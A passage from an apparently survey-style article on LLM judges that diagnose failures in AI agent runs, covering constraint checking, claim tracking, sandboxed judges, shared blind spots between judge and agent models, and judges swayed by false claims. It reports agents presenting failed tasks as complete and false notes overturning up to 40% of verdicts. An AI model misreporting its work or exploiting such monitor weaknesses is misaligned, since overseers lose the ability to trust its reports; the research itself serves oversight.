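Programs that rely on error messages have a similar weakness. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a system that works out the format of the logs from one sample and generates a parser for the rest. The parser records whether each run succeeded and which parts of the agent software reported an exception. An agent that miscounts produces no exception, so the system needed a fallback for such silent failures.

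Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines agents that summarise their own history when it grows too long. In one failed run, the summary recorded "$531.00" beside a person's name, although the environment had returned different transactions, and the agent used the wrong value in its final sum. The agents wrote these summaries for themselves, but a judge's summary could contain the same kind of mistake. The judge might then find an error that the agent never made, or miss a real one because the summary had corrected it.

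Hiding text is safer than deleting it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, describes this approach for RootSE, a benchmark of coding runs. A program hides text that matches patterns of irrelevant content, and an investigating model retrieves the details it needs. *TrajAudit* combines this with a preliminary diagnosis. A model reads the failed test and its error message, then identifies the phase of the work most likely to contain the fault, and the investigating model starts there. Engineers work in a similar way, but a wrong first diagnosis could send the investigating model to the wrong part of the log. *TRAJDEBUG* requires verbatim evidence for the errors it reports, which guards against relying on a faulty paraphrase.

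### What happens inside the model

A judge that names the wrong step may still have registered the right one. Zheng and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a log, it represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers took the list x̂ at the end of each step, rescaled to a common range, and trained a simple classifier called a linear probe to give labelled error steps a high score:

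s = w · x̂ + b

The weights w and the constant b are fitted on training runs with known labels. For each new run, the probe outputs the step with the highest score.

They then tried to make the models themselves use this information, in a procedure they call grafting. It works on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another:

1. Use labelled runs to find up to five heads that tend to focus on the error step.
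2. Find up to five heads that have a strong influence on which step number the model prints.
3. On a new run, let the first group of heads vote for a step.
4. Adjust the second group to make the model more likely to print that step's number.

The table gives exact-step accuracy averaged over the seven models. For prompting, it uses the best of three prompts for each model.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
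|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18% | 8% |
| Grafting | 31% | 21% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 24% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about the error than appears in their answers, but the evidence is mixed. The probe and the choice of heads both depend on labelled examples, which the prompted models never received. A probe could learn that labels tend to fall early in a run or on a particular agent, without using any information about what went wrong. Comparing it with a classifier given only each step's position and agent would help to rule this out. The researchers also trained probes at two points in every layer, and if they chose the best point using the test runs, the reported accuracy is too high.

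The probe's accuracy also fell by 19 points on the long runs, and by the earlier calculation only about 5 of those points are due to chance. If long runs only made it harder for a model to report what it had detected, the probe's accuracy should have fallen less. The signal may be weaker in long logs, or the probe may have had too few long runs to learn from, since Who&When contains only 58.

It is unclear whether large models have the same gap between the information in their internal activations and the answers they give. Researchers outside the companies that build the closed models can't probe them. When prompted directly, the closed models named the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones, which matches or exceeds the average probe on the small models.

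## Does it help to give the judge checks, evidence or tools?

A plain judge must find the relevant facts in the log, check them and decide which error mattered, all in one reading. Several research teams have moved part of this work to a program, to separate model calls or to a sandbox where the judge can run code. Whether this helps depends largely on how reliable the added evidence is, since bad evidence can make a judge less accurate than it would be with the log alone.

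### Checking a run against rules

AgentRx, from Barke and colleagues, checks a run against a set of rules and gives the judge a list of violations. It works in six stages:

1. A program converts the log into a common format with numbered steps, agent names, tool calls and outputs, so the later stages can treat logs from different agent software alike.
2. A model writes global constraints, which should hold in any run. It draws them from the tools' schemas (formal descriptions of the inputs each tool accepts and the outputs it returns) and from the written policy, if there is one.
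3. The model writes dynamic constraints for this particular run, based on the task and the steps so far.
4. Each constraint has a guard, a condition that determines the steps to which it applies.
5. Where the guard is met, a program or a model checks the constraint. Any violation goes into a log with its step number and the evidence.
6. The judge reads the trajectory and the violation log, then names a step and a category.

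Write T≤k for the run up to step k, G for a constraint's guard and Φ for its check. Then:

G(T≤k) = 0: skip the constraint at step k

G(T≤k) = 1: Φ(T≤k) returns "satisfied" or "violated", with evidence

Without guards, a rule about refunds would be tested at steps that have nothing to do with refunds, and many of the results would be meaningless.

For the T-shirt run, the model wrote a dynamic constraint for step 7. Its guard requires an agent message that mentions T-shirts. The check, a short Python program, extracts the number from the message and counts the variants marked available in the latest get_product_details output. The two numbers differ, so the program reports a violation, with "Misinterpretation of Tool Output" as the suggested category.

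The judge then doesn't have to count shirts, but it still has to decide which violation matters. If a policy constraint also flagged the missing authentication at step 3, the log would contain two violations. The judge should pick the first one that explains the failure. It may overrule a log entry that the trajectory contradicts.

A program can't check every rule. For example, one policy constraint requires the agent to describe any cancellation, return or change and get the customer's explicit agreement before carrying it out. To check this, a model marks each of three criteria as a clear pass, a clear failure or unclear, and reports a violation only if there is a clear failure. This should reduce false alarms, though it will miss some real violations. On the retail runs, adding such model-based checks to the programmed ones raised exact-step accuracy from 36.8% to 41.4%.

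#### How much the checks helped

Both versions of Barke and colleagues' paper include results with GPT-5 as the judge. The table compares the exact-step accuracy of the plain judge with that of the best AgentRx configuration.

| Collection | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Retail (29, then 39 runs) | 32.2% → 54.0% | 29.9% → 42.7% |
| Flash | 80.9% → 83.3% | 80.2% → 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 31.8% → 31.8% | 32.6% → 36.4% |
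| RelWork | not in this version | 51.9% → 61.5% |

The retail gain shrank from 22 points (about six of 29 runs) in the first version to 13 points (about five of 39) in the second. The original 54% was probably too high, because it was the best of several configurations scored on the same 29 runs. The six configurations that gave the judge violations ranged in accuracy from 36.8% to 54.0%. Their average of 44% is a fairer estimate of accuracy with violations, and it is close to the revised figure. All six did better than the plain judge, so the direction of the effect on retail runs is more certain than its size.

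With the violations, the judge's wrong answers were also closer to the label. In the first version, the average distance on the retail runs fell from 5.7 steps to 2.4, and the share of answers within five steps rose from 67% to 84%.

The small gain on Flash is weak evidence about the effect of constraints, because in both versions it came from the checklist of yes-or-no questions without violations. The first version's unchanged 31.8% on Magentic-One also came from the checklist alone. When the judge received violations on the full Magentic-One set, its accuracy fell to between 24% and 27%.

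#### Why violations can mislead

A constraint can itself be wrong. The program for the T-shirt count looks for a number directly before the word "available" and, if there is none, takes the first number in the message. Suppose the agent had correctly written that there were 12 T-shirt options, of which 10 were available. The program would take 12, compare it with the correct count of 10, and report a miscount that never happened. A judge that relied on the log would then mark a correct step as an error.

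Other violations are real but harmless, like the missing authentication that the agent later corrected. These can greatly outnumber the errors that matter. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the constraints, the system reported 356 violations on the retail runs, or about nine per run. Annotators had recorded an average of 1.3 failures per run on the original 29. Several violations can describe the same failure, but most of them were probably irrelevant to the cause. The judge's prompt includes a warning that some violations may be false positives, but the judge has to identify them itself.

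Retail runs suit this method because their tools return structured data that a program can count or compare. The Magentic-One runs consist largely of web pages and files, and they have no written policy. The missing policy is probably the smaller problem, because on the retail runs global constraints alone raised accuracy to 41.4%, dynamic ones alone raised it to 43.7%, and using both, the default, raised it to 48.3%.

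How the model writes the constraints may also matter. It can write them all at once from the full log, or step by step from what has happened so far. Writing them all at once worked better on the retail runs. For Magentic-One, Barke and colleagues tried the step-by-step method only on the 27 runs of at most 50 steps, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 46.9%. That gain amounts to little more than one run, and these runs were also shorter, so it is unclear whether the method caused the improvement.

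Results with other judge models are less consistent. In the revised version, o3's score on the retail runs rose from 29.1% to 34.2% with violations and the checklist, but fell to 27.4% with violations alone. It fell to 21.4% when o3 had to name the step first and then the category, the same arrangement that had given GPT-5 its 54% in the first version. With DeepSeek-V3.2, violations improved category accuracy by six to nine points on Flash and retail but made little difference on the other two collections. A team that adopts such a system should therefore test the judge on its own runs with and without the violation log.

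### Following the agent's claims

Many errors in research runs break no rule that a program could check. For example, an agent may search properly, read a relevant page and then treat a guess as fact. For these errors, Wang, Feng and colleagues built DRIFT, which tracks the agent's claims instead of checking its actions one by one.

A model first reads the whole run and writes a ledger of claims that could affect the answer. Each entry records the claim, its type, the span that introduces it, the span where it first affects the agent's decisions, the later spans that use it, and how firmly the agent holds it. A claim counts as consequential once the agent relies on it.

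The next stage checks whether the run contains evidence for each consequential claim, and gives it one of four labels:

- Direct: the evidence establishes the claim.
- Weak: there is related evidence, but the decisive link is partial or unchecked, for example because the agent read only a search snippet.
- Missing: nothing in the run supports the claim.
- Conflicting: something in the run contradicts it.

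Finally, a dependency tracer decides which spans to report. It reports a poorly supported claim only if the agent also committed to it, reused it or put it in the answer.

In the census example, the agent used the surrounding district's 2021 population instead of the town's. With each step as its own span, the ledger might contain these entries:

| Claim | Introduced | Used later | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
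| The town had 41,200 people in 2011 | 6 | 7, 8 | Direct |
| The town had 58,600 people in 2021 | 6 | 7, 8 | Conflicting |
| The town grew by 17,400 people | 7 | 8 | Conflicting |

The article gives 58,600 as the district's population, so the second claim conflicts with the agent's own source. The tracer would report steps 6, 7 and 8, which are the harmful spans. The misspelt name at step 2 would not count, because the agent never relied on it.

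Wang, Feng and colleagues compared DRIFT with plain prompting and with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which they adapted to read the runs. The table gives span F1, then first-error accuracy, as percentages over all 1,000 TELBench runs.

| Model | Plain | Codex | Claude Code | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 / 10.3 | 12.1 / 6.4 | 20.2 / 9.9 | 50.5 / 23.7 |
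| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 / 14.9 | 34.5 / 15.6 | 37.7 / 17.5 | 52.5 / 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 21.9 / 11.3 | 24.3 / 11.9 | 29.8 / 14.9 | 54.9 / 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 / 15.7 | 35.0 / 15.7 | 29.0 / 14.2 | 48.4 / 19.9 |

DRIFT raised F1 by 17 to 33 points, and not just by flagging more spans. On the easy runs, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 63% and its precision from 43% to 64%. The general coding agents gave much smaller and less consistent gains, and DeepSeek did considerably worse inside Codex than with a plain prompt. Giving a judge more freedom to explore a log apparently doesn't make up for not knowing what to look for.

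First-error accuracy improved much less, by 4 to 13 points. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 30 points for both span localisation and first-error accuracy, but only the F1 results support that figure. On the hard runs, DRIFT found the first error in 7% to 12% of cases. Claude Code matched DRIFT on these runs with GPT-5.4 (7.25%), and Codex slightly outperformed it with Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.5% against 9.0%).

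The large difference between the two measures may partly reflect how closely DRIFT's reporting rule follows the benchmark's definition of an error. The tracer reports spans that commit to, reuse, amplify or finalise a bad claim, which is almost the same list that the annotators worked from. Once DRIFT has identified one bad claim, it can be credited for every later span that uses it. This helps a developer see how much of a run was affected, but it doesn't find the origin if the ledger begins too late. The same team wrote the definition and built the judge. Giving the plain judge an equally detailed account of which spans to report would show how much the ledger itself contributes.

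Wang, Feng and colleagues added the stages one at a time. The ledger improved results most, and the support check and dependency tracing added smaller improvements. Recall rose most on errors involving evidence and the task's conditions, which the method was designed for.

### A judge that can run code

AgentRx and DRIFT both rely on what the log contains, which isn't always enough. When a coding agent's fix fails a test, the agent may have written bad code, or the test may fail at random. If the log contains only one run of the test, nobody can tell which by reading it. Running the test twenty more times would probably show which.

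AutoTriage, from Hu and colleagues, uses a judge to decide whether a coding agent's failure was the agent's fault or was caused by a defect in the task. The judge has three modes. In the first, it sees only the text of the run. In the second, it works as an agent with read-only access. The third, which gives it the most access, lets it execute code, run tests and analyse error logs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software environment.

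Hu and colleagues tested three models in each of three modes. GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox agreed best with the human labels, at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between the human annotators. If the two possible answers were equally common, these figures would mean that the judge disagreed with the labels on about 8% of cases, and the annotators with each other on about 4%. The judge's kappa may be slightly too high because it is the best of nine results.

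This result can't be compared with the accuracies for AgentRx or DRIFT, because choosing who was at fault is much easier than choosing one step out of 36. It also doesn't show that a sandbox always helps, since Hu and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the model. A model has to think of a useful experiment, run it correctly and interpret the result. A poor experiment can add false evidence, as a poor constraint can.

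The weaker models also tended to blame the task too often, constructing plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the root cause. A team that relied on them to remove defective tasks from a benchmark would discard sound tasks that the agent couldn't do, and the remaining tasks would make the agent look better than it is.

Tests also cannot settle every question. Running code can show that a test is unreliable, but deciding whether a specification was ambiguous still requires judging how a competent programmer would have read it.

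### One judge or several narrow ones

Another way to make the judge's work easier is to ask smaller questions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) presents AgentScope, which has a separate check for each of ten failure categories, such as repeating steps, stopping too early or calling a tool wrongly. A model first turns the log into a graph that summarizes each step's purpose, reasoning and action. The checks then run on the relevant parts of the graph, and a final judge chooses one decisive error from their findings.

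The check for mismatched actions, for example, receives the purpose of the previous step and the tool call that followed, and returns true or false with a reason. It doesn't have to read a hundred steps or choose among ten categories, so there is less to overlook.

Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on Who&When and on AgentErrata, their own set of 303 runs with inserted errors. The table shows exact-step accuracy first for a plain judge that reads step by step, then for AgentScope, when neither is given the correct answer.

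| Model | AgentErrata | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9% → 30.0% | 15.1% → 28.6% | 17.2% → 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.3% → 31.4% | 25.4% → 25.4% | 24.1% → 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% → 35.0% | 34.1% → 36.5% | 15.5% → 25.9% |

The gains on AgentErrata are large, but the benchmark is close to a best case for the method. Bi and colleagues inserted errors from the same ten categories that the checks look for. They also started from successful runs, which often contain harmless mistakes. A judge that stops at its first suspicion would often pick one of those mistakes before reaching the inserted error, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 1.3%.

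On Who&When, where the errors arose naturally, AgentScope helped GPT-4o considerably and GPT-5.1 not at all. On the long runs, counting answers within three steps of the labelled one as correct, GPT-5.1 scored 29% inside AgentScope and 45% with step-by-step reading. Bi and colleagues attribute this to Who&When generally labelling the first mistake, while AgentScope's final judge picks the error that best explains the outcome, often a later step in the same chain of events. If they are right, the checks may have found the labelled mistake and the final judge may have passed over it. Counting how often the labelled step was among the candidates would test this directly.

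AgentScope also raised category accuracy on AgentErrata from 21% to 44% with GPT-4o, even though the plain judge had the list of categories in its prompt. A run counts as correct if any predicted category matches the label, so a method that returns several categories has an advantage.

Narrow checks need many more model calls than a plain judge, which reads the whole run at once in a single call. With GPT-4o, checking a 4-step run took 7 calls and about 25 seconds, while a 120-step run took 242 calls and over 12 minutes. A fairer comparison would let the plain judge make a similar number of calls, for example by reading the run many times and taking the most common answer.

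Narrow checks also cover only the errors their designers thought of. The miscounted T-shirts don't fit any of AgentScope's ten categories well. The nearest is probably "Context Miss", which means overlooking relevant information from earlier in the run, but the agent had seen the list and miscounted it. A general judge alongside the narrow ones could catch such cases but would also raise more false alarms.

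### Catching mechanical errors with a parser

A program can detect some errors without a language model, such as a malformed tool call, a call to a tool that doesn't exist or an access error from a website, and it gives the same answer every time. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, using a parser to extract each tool call and the reasoning that came with it. A GPT-5 judge then compares what the agent was trying to do with what it did, without having to search the raw log.

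They separate system-level errors, which concern tools and web access, from task-level errors, such as stopping a search too soon. This keeps a blocked website from counting as bad reasoning.

Their counts for one agent, MiroThinker-30B, show roughly how many errors a parser could handle alone. Across four benchmarks, the agent took 19,574 steps, and 7,242 of them contained a system-level error. Malformed calls and wrong tool names or arguments account for about 11% of these errors. Blocked, missing or unreadable pages account for another 17%, and a program could probably recognise most of them from error codes and keywords. But in 64% of the errors, the agent chose an unsuitable tool or source, and identifying those requires understanding what the agent was trying to do.

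Those 64% also depend on GPT-5's judgment, and some of the labels look debatable. One label covers searching the general web when a specialised source would have been better. The agent had only a general search tool and a tool for opening pages, so it could reach a specialised source only by opening its address directly. On GAIA, the judge applied this label to 1,163 of 4,362 steps.

Mechanical errors are also poor evidence of why a run failed. On GAIA, 72% of the agent's steps contained a system-level error, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, a harder set of web searches, only 25% of steps contained such an error and the agent got 17% right. (Yu and colleagues write that a third benchmark, XBench-DS, has the highest concentration of these errors, but their table shows almost twice its rate on GAIA.) Agents evidently recover from most mechanical errors. If a parser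 passes all of them to a judge as possible causes of the failure, this creates the same problem as AgentRx's surplus violations. The parser would be more useful if it also recorded whether a later call succeeded, so that the judge could set aside errors the agent had repaired.

### Giving the judge the correct answer

The simplest evidence to give the judge is the task's correct answer, if there is one. In the original Who&When tests, adding it raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on the short runs by ten points. But AgentJudgeBench found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the reference verdict slightly less often when given the correct answer.

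Bi and colleagues repeated the Who&When test with GPT-4o and two newer models. The table shows each model's exact-step accuracy, first without access to the correct answer and then with it.

| Model and procedure | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 16.7% → 14.3% | 5.2% → 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.1% → 23.0% | 17.2% → 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1, all at once | 21.4% → 23.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
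| GPT-5.1, step by step | 25.4% → 26.2% | 24.1% → 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all at once | 27.0% → 25.4% | 3.6% → 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, step by step | 34.1% → 36.5% | 15.5% → 17.2% |

With the answer, GPT-4o got ten more of the 126 short runs right when it read them step by step, much as in the original test. Every other change in the table is three runs or fewer in either direction, which could easily be chance. The answer therefore seems to help mainly when a weaker model reads a short run without seeing how it ends.

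That makes sense, because such a judge otherwise has little evidence to use. At step 7 of the census example, the agent subtracts two figures correctly and gets 17,400. A judge that has read only this far may see nothing wrong, but if it knows that the correct answer is 2,700, it can tell at once that something is wrong. A judge that reads the whole run and knows it failed learns less from the answer, and a stronger model may notice the mixed-up figures without being given the answer.

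Even then, the answer shows where the wrong number appears, which may be after the error that caused it. The census judge might blame the subtraction at step 7, though the agent took the wrong figure at step 6. This may partly explain why the answer didn't help on the long runs, where the cause and the wrong result can be far apart. AgentScope did no better with the answer on AgentErrata either. All three models scored about 1.7 points lower, a drop of five runs out of 303.

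AgentJudgeBench instead tests whether judges can tell if a chain of tool calls accomplished the task. The judges already see the whole chain, so a reference adds less information, and it can lead them to mark down a valid alternative. The correct answer can therefore help judges locate errors and still make their verdicts on task success slightly worse.

Information about the outcome can also affect how many errors a judge reports. Yu and colleagues found that the share of MiroThinker runs without a task-level error nearly matched the share of correct answers on all four benchmarks (17% and 17%, 45% and 42%, 62% and 63%, and 72% and 73%). They take this as support for their categories. But annotators for TELBench found errors in more than a third of successful runs, so the close match is a little suspicious. A judge that knew or inferred the outcome, and looked for errors mainly in failed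 runs, would also produce this match.

If a team has the correct answer, it is probably safer to give the judge only the final value than a full reference solution, and to tell the judge that other methods are acceptable. The team should also measure the judge's accuracy on labelled runs with and without the answer. Only the accuracy without the answer is relevant for a judge that will read live runs, where nobody knows the answer yet.

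## Do judges miss the errors that the agents themselves miss?

When an error survives to the end of a run, the agent has usually failed to notice it. The judge is often a similar model, trained on much of the same text, so it may overlook the same error. There are three ways this could happen:

- **Shared blind spot.** The judge lacks the same knowledge or skill as the agent. In the T-shirt run, a judge that counts long lists badly may also arrive at 11.
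- **Self-preference.** The judge favours text that resembles its own. It may be lenient about "11 available" because the reply reads like one it would have written.
- **Acceptance of the agent's account.** The judge treats what the agent says it did or found as evidence. It reads "11 available" and never checks the flags.

A judge should be most likely to miss the same errors as the agent, and to favor the agent's output, when the two are similar models. But a judge from any company can be misled by a false report from the agent.

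### How much a second judge adds

Suppose two judges miss errors at rates m₁ and m₂, and r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent. The share of errors that both judges miss is:

both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If two judges each miss 30% of errors independently, they both miss the same 9%. If their misses are correlated with r = 0.5, they both miss the same 19.5%. Adding the second judge's flags therefore catches another 21% of all errors in the independent case, but only 10.5% in the correlated one. When the two miss rates are equal, a correlation of r reduces the second judge's benefit by a fraction r.

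The formula also applies to an agent and its judge. Suppose an agent overlooks 30% of its own errors, and a judge would miss 30% of all the agent's errors. If their misses are independent, the judge misses 30% of the errors that the agent left in the run. If r = 0.5, it misses 65% of them, or 19.5 of the 30 left from every 100 errors. A judge that would catch most errors overall can therefore still miss most of those the agent leaves in the run.

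### Shared errors in question answering

Two large studies from 2025 measured how similar models' errors are, but neither used agent trajectories. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used question answering. Its similarity measure, κ_p, has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models would agree if they were as good at finding the correct answer as the pair being compared. For example, if two models each give the correct option a probability of 70% and there are nine wrong options, expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/9 = 0.50. If they actually agree 65% of the time, κ_p is 0.30.

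Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions from MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble better judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple choice (51% against 41%).

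This could happen because the judge shares the model's false beliefs and so marks its wrong answers as right. It could also happen because the judge prefers familiar text. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and the researchers note that they established only a correlation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two collections of multiple-choice results and 1,800 résumé-job description pairs. On HELM, which has 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

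After adjustment for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did, by 2 points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any link between them.

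These percentages can't replace r in the formula because they measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Many models can also choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible, as people do, and not because of their training.

It is unclear how far either result applies to agent runs. A judge that doesn't know a fact can't find it in a multiple-choice question, but the evidence of an agent's error is often in the log. If the agent misread a digit, a second reading by the same model might well catch it. But the judge also reads the agent's reasoning, which could lead it to the same wrong conclusion.

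### Strong judges also agree because they are right

Two judges that are each right 95% of the time agree on about 90% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent, so high agreement alone doesn't show that they tend to make the same mistakes. High accuracy alone doesn't explain the 2025 results, though, because Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong.

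Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues saw this among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this similarity. When the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, while weaker models are more likely to give different answers. Question difficulty seems a less likely explanation, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions.

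A pair of judges whose misses are more correlated can still be the better choice if each judge misses fewer errors. If two judges each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of r = 0.2, 13.2% of errors get past both. If two stronger judges each miss 10% with r = 0.6, only 6.4% do. A developer choosing a pair should therefore compare the share of errors that both judges miss on labelled runs, because choosing the pair that disagrees most could favour weak judges.

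### Phone runs that nearly every judge gets wrong

Wang, Gu and colleagues searched their phone benchmark for agent runs on which at least four of five judge designs gave the wrong verdict. Out of 931 runs, they found 48 with GPT-5-mini as the judge model and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They then sorted these runs by cause. In a sample of 30, two raters chose the same cause 29 times.

| Wrong verdict | Cause | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
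|---|---|---|---|
| Success rejected | The judge relies on the last screenshot and misses earlier evidence | 12 | 1 |
| Success rejected | The judge applies a stricter standard than the task does | 9 | 4 |
| Success rejected | No screenshot shows the change that the agent made | 7 | 1 |
| Success rejected | The run lacks visual confirmation of an action such as a deletion | 2 | 1 |
| Failure accepted | The screen looks right, and the judge doesn't check further | 8 | 17 |
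| Failure accepted | The judge overlooks a condition of the task | 5 | 27 |
| Failure accepted | The agent completed only part of the task | 5 | 27 |

Failed runs that the judges accepted bear most directly on this question, because in them the judge overlooked something that the agent also got wrong. In one run, the agent had to create a note. It typed the correct name and text but never saved the file, and the judges took the text on the screen as success. In another, the agent had to find the nearest parking lot and opened one from a list of search results. None of the judges checked whether it was the nearest.

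The two lists share 22 runs, whereas independent errors would produce an overlap of only about four. Of the 18 failed runs that most GPT-5-mini designs accepted, most Qwen designs also accepted 17, so Qwen would have been almost useless as a second judge on those runs. GPT-5-mini would have been more useful as a second judge for Qwen, because at least two GPT-5-mini designs rejected 54 of the 71 failed runs that most Qwen designs accepted.

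If we treat each list as one judge's misses on the 439 failed runs, the correlation (r) is about 0.44. The highest value possible with such unequal miss rates is 0.47. However, both lists contain only runs that several designs missed, so the correlation for ordinary mistakes could be quite different.

Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that the 22 shared cases are ambiguous. That is plausible for some, but an unsaved note is a clear failure if the task was to create a file. Checking whether the human annotators initially disagreed about these runs would help settle this.

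The overlap shows that two judge models share blind spots with each other, but not that they share them with the agents. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B also served as two of the four agents, but the researchers don't report the judges' errors separately for each agent.

### Is a judge more lenient towards its own family?

Testing whether judges miss the errors they make as agents requires every judge to read the same runs, because some agents' errors are harder to judge than others'. In *PADMÉ* (2026), 25 judges averaged 65% accuracy on a Nemotron model's runs and 70% to 75% on those of the other two agents. The Nemotron model was itself 15.7 points less accurate on its own runs than on other agents' runs, but this doesn't establish a blind spot for its own errors, because its runs were harder for judges in general.

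*GAUGE* (2026) avoids this by having two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, score the same conversations between agents and simulated users. It then compares two differences:

same-family preference = (Opus score − GPT score on Claude agents) − (Opus score − GPT score on other agents)

The result was 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. If Opus simply scored every agent higher by the same amount, the two differences would cancel out. The 0.75-point gap could come from Opus overrating Claude agents, GPT-5.5 underrating them, or both.

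*AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both judged a set of runs that the two models had produced. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each preferred the agent from the other family. Half of this imbalance came from a rating of how pleasant the agent was to work with, which suggests a preference for a familiar style more than a shared inability to see errors.

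The effect was smaller on a more factual question. *INFUSE* (2026) tests whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can take control of the agent. Judges from three families scored 2,996 runs, and GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 points more lenient towards GPT agents than towards others. Like the other two comparisons, this one measures judges against each other, so it doesn't show which judge was right or which errors any of them missed.

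*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models as both agents and judges, and three data scientists reviewed the steps that the judges flagged. It found no significant leniency by judges towards agents from their own model family. Its published counts for the τ-bench retail runs also allow a rough test of whether judges miss the errors that agents miss. The table shows how many flags human reviewers confirmed as being at the right step.

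| Judge | GPT-OSS-20B agent | Qwen3 agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 195 | 119 |
| Qwen3-235B | 105 | 77 |

The Qwen judge found 65% as many errors as the GPT-OSS judge on the Qwen agent and 54% as many on the GPT-OSS agent. If judges overlooked their own family's errors, the first figure should be lower than the second. It is higher, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers checked only flagged steps, so the counts leave out any error that all the judges missed and can't show whether the two families share a blind spot.

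### Taking the agent's word for it

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which the agent failed but presented the task as done. On τ²-Bench, five judge models tried to distinguish these false successes from real ones under several prompts. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even when the judge had the full task specification.

Judges can't be missing errors only because they believe the agent's final message. On another benchmark, AppWorld, the agents wrote no final message, and GPT-4o still reached only 0.537 at best. The paper's explanation is that judges take a long, complex series of tool calls as a sign of completion, whether or not any call changed the data. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do better.

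The judges also rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more like failures than false successes were. Both kinds of run failed, so neither should necessarily rank higher, though the paper calls the judges' ranking the opposite of the truth. The result suggests that judges recognise a failure more easily when the agent admits it.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a false claim can override evidence. Their judges had the full trajectory and tools for inspecting the agent's work. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run. The researchers then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed the 200 rows but failed the run.

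Across four judges and five datasets, notes containing false claims of success or failure overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. The effect was about half as large when the false claim appeared as one of the agent's own messages. False claims of failure were more persuasive than false claims of success on four of the five datasets. Both findings suggest that an agent's claim to have succeeded misleads judges less often than the 40% figure implies.

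Brown and colleagues had three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. For the two Claude judges, they classified 67% to 75% of the cases as over-trust, in which the judge reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it, so a blind spot does not explain those errors.

Developers may not always need to hide the agent's reasoning from the judge. When Wang, Gu and colleagues added the reasoning to three screenshots from each phone run, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.8%, while Qwen's stayed at 83.8%. But these totals could combine opposite effects, since the reasoning might help a judge recognise successes that the screenshots don't show and also persuade it to accept more failures.

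### A test that would separate the causes

None of these studies isolates all three causes. A test that did would need judges from several model families, agents from those same families, and people who label the errors without seeing any model's suggestions, which could bias them. Every judge would also need to read every run.

Let R(J, A) be the share of agent A's labelled errors that judge J finds. If J₁ and A₁ come from one family and J₂ and A₂ from another:

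own-family gap = [R(J₁, A₂) − R(J₁, A₁)] − [R(J₂, A₂) − R(J₂, A₁)]

A positive gap means that the judges find relatively fewer of their own family's errors. The formula cancels out any overall difference between the judges, and any difference in how hard the two agents' errors are to find. The researchers would then repeat the test on altered versions of the same runs:

| Change to the run | Result | Likely cause |
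|---|---|---|
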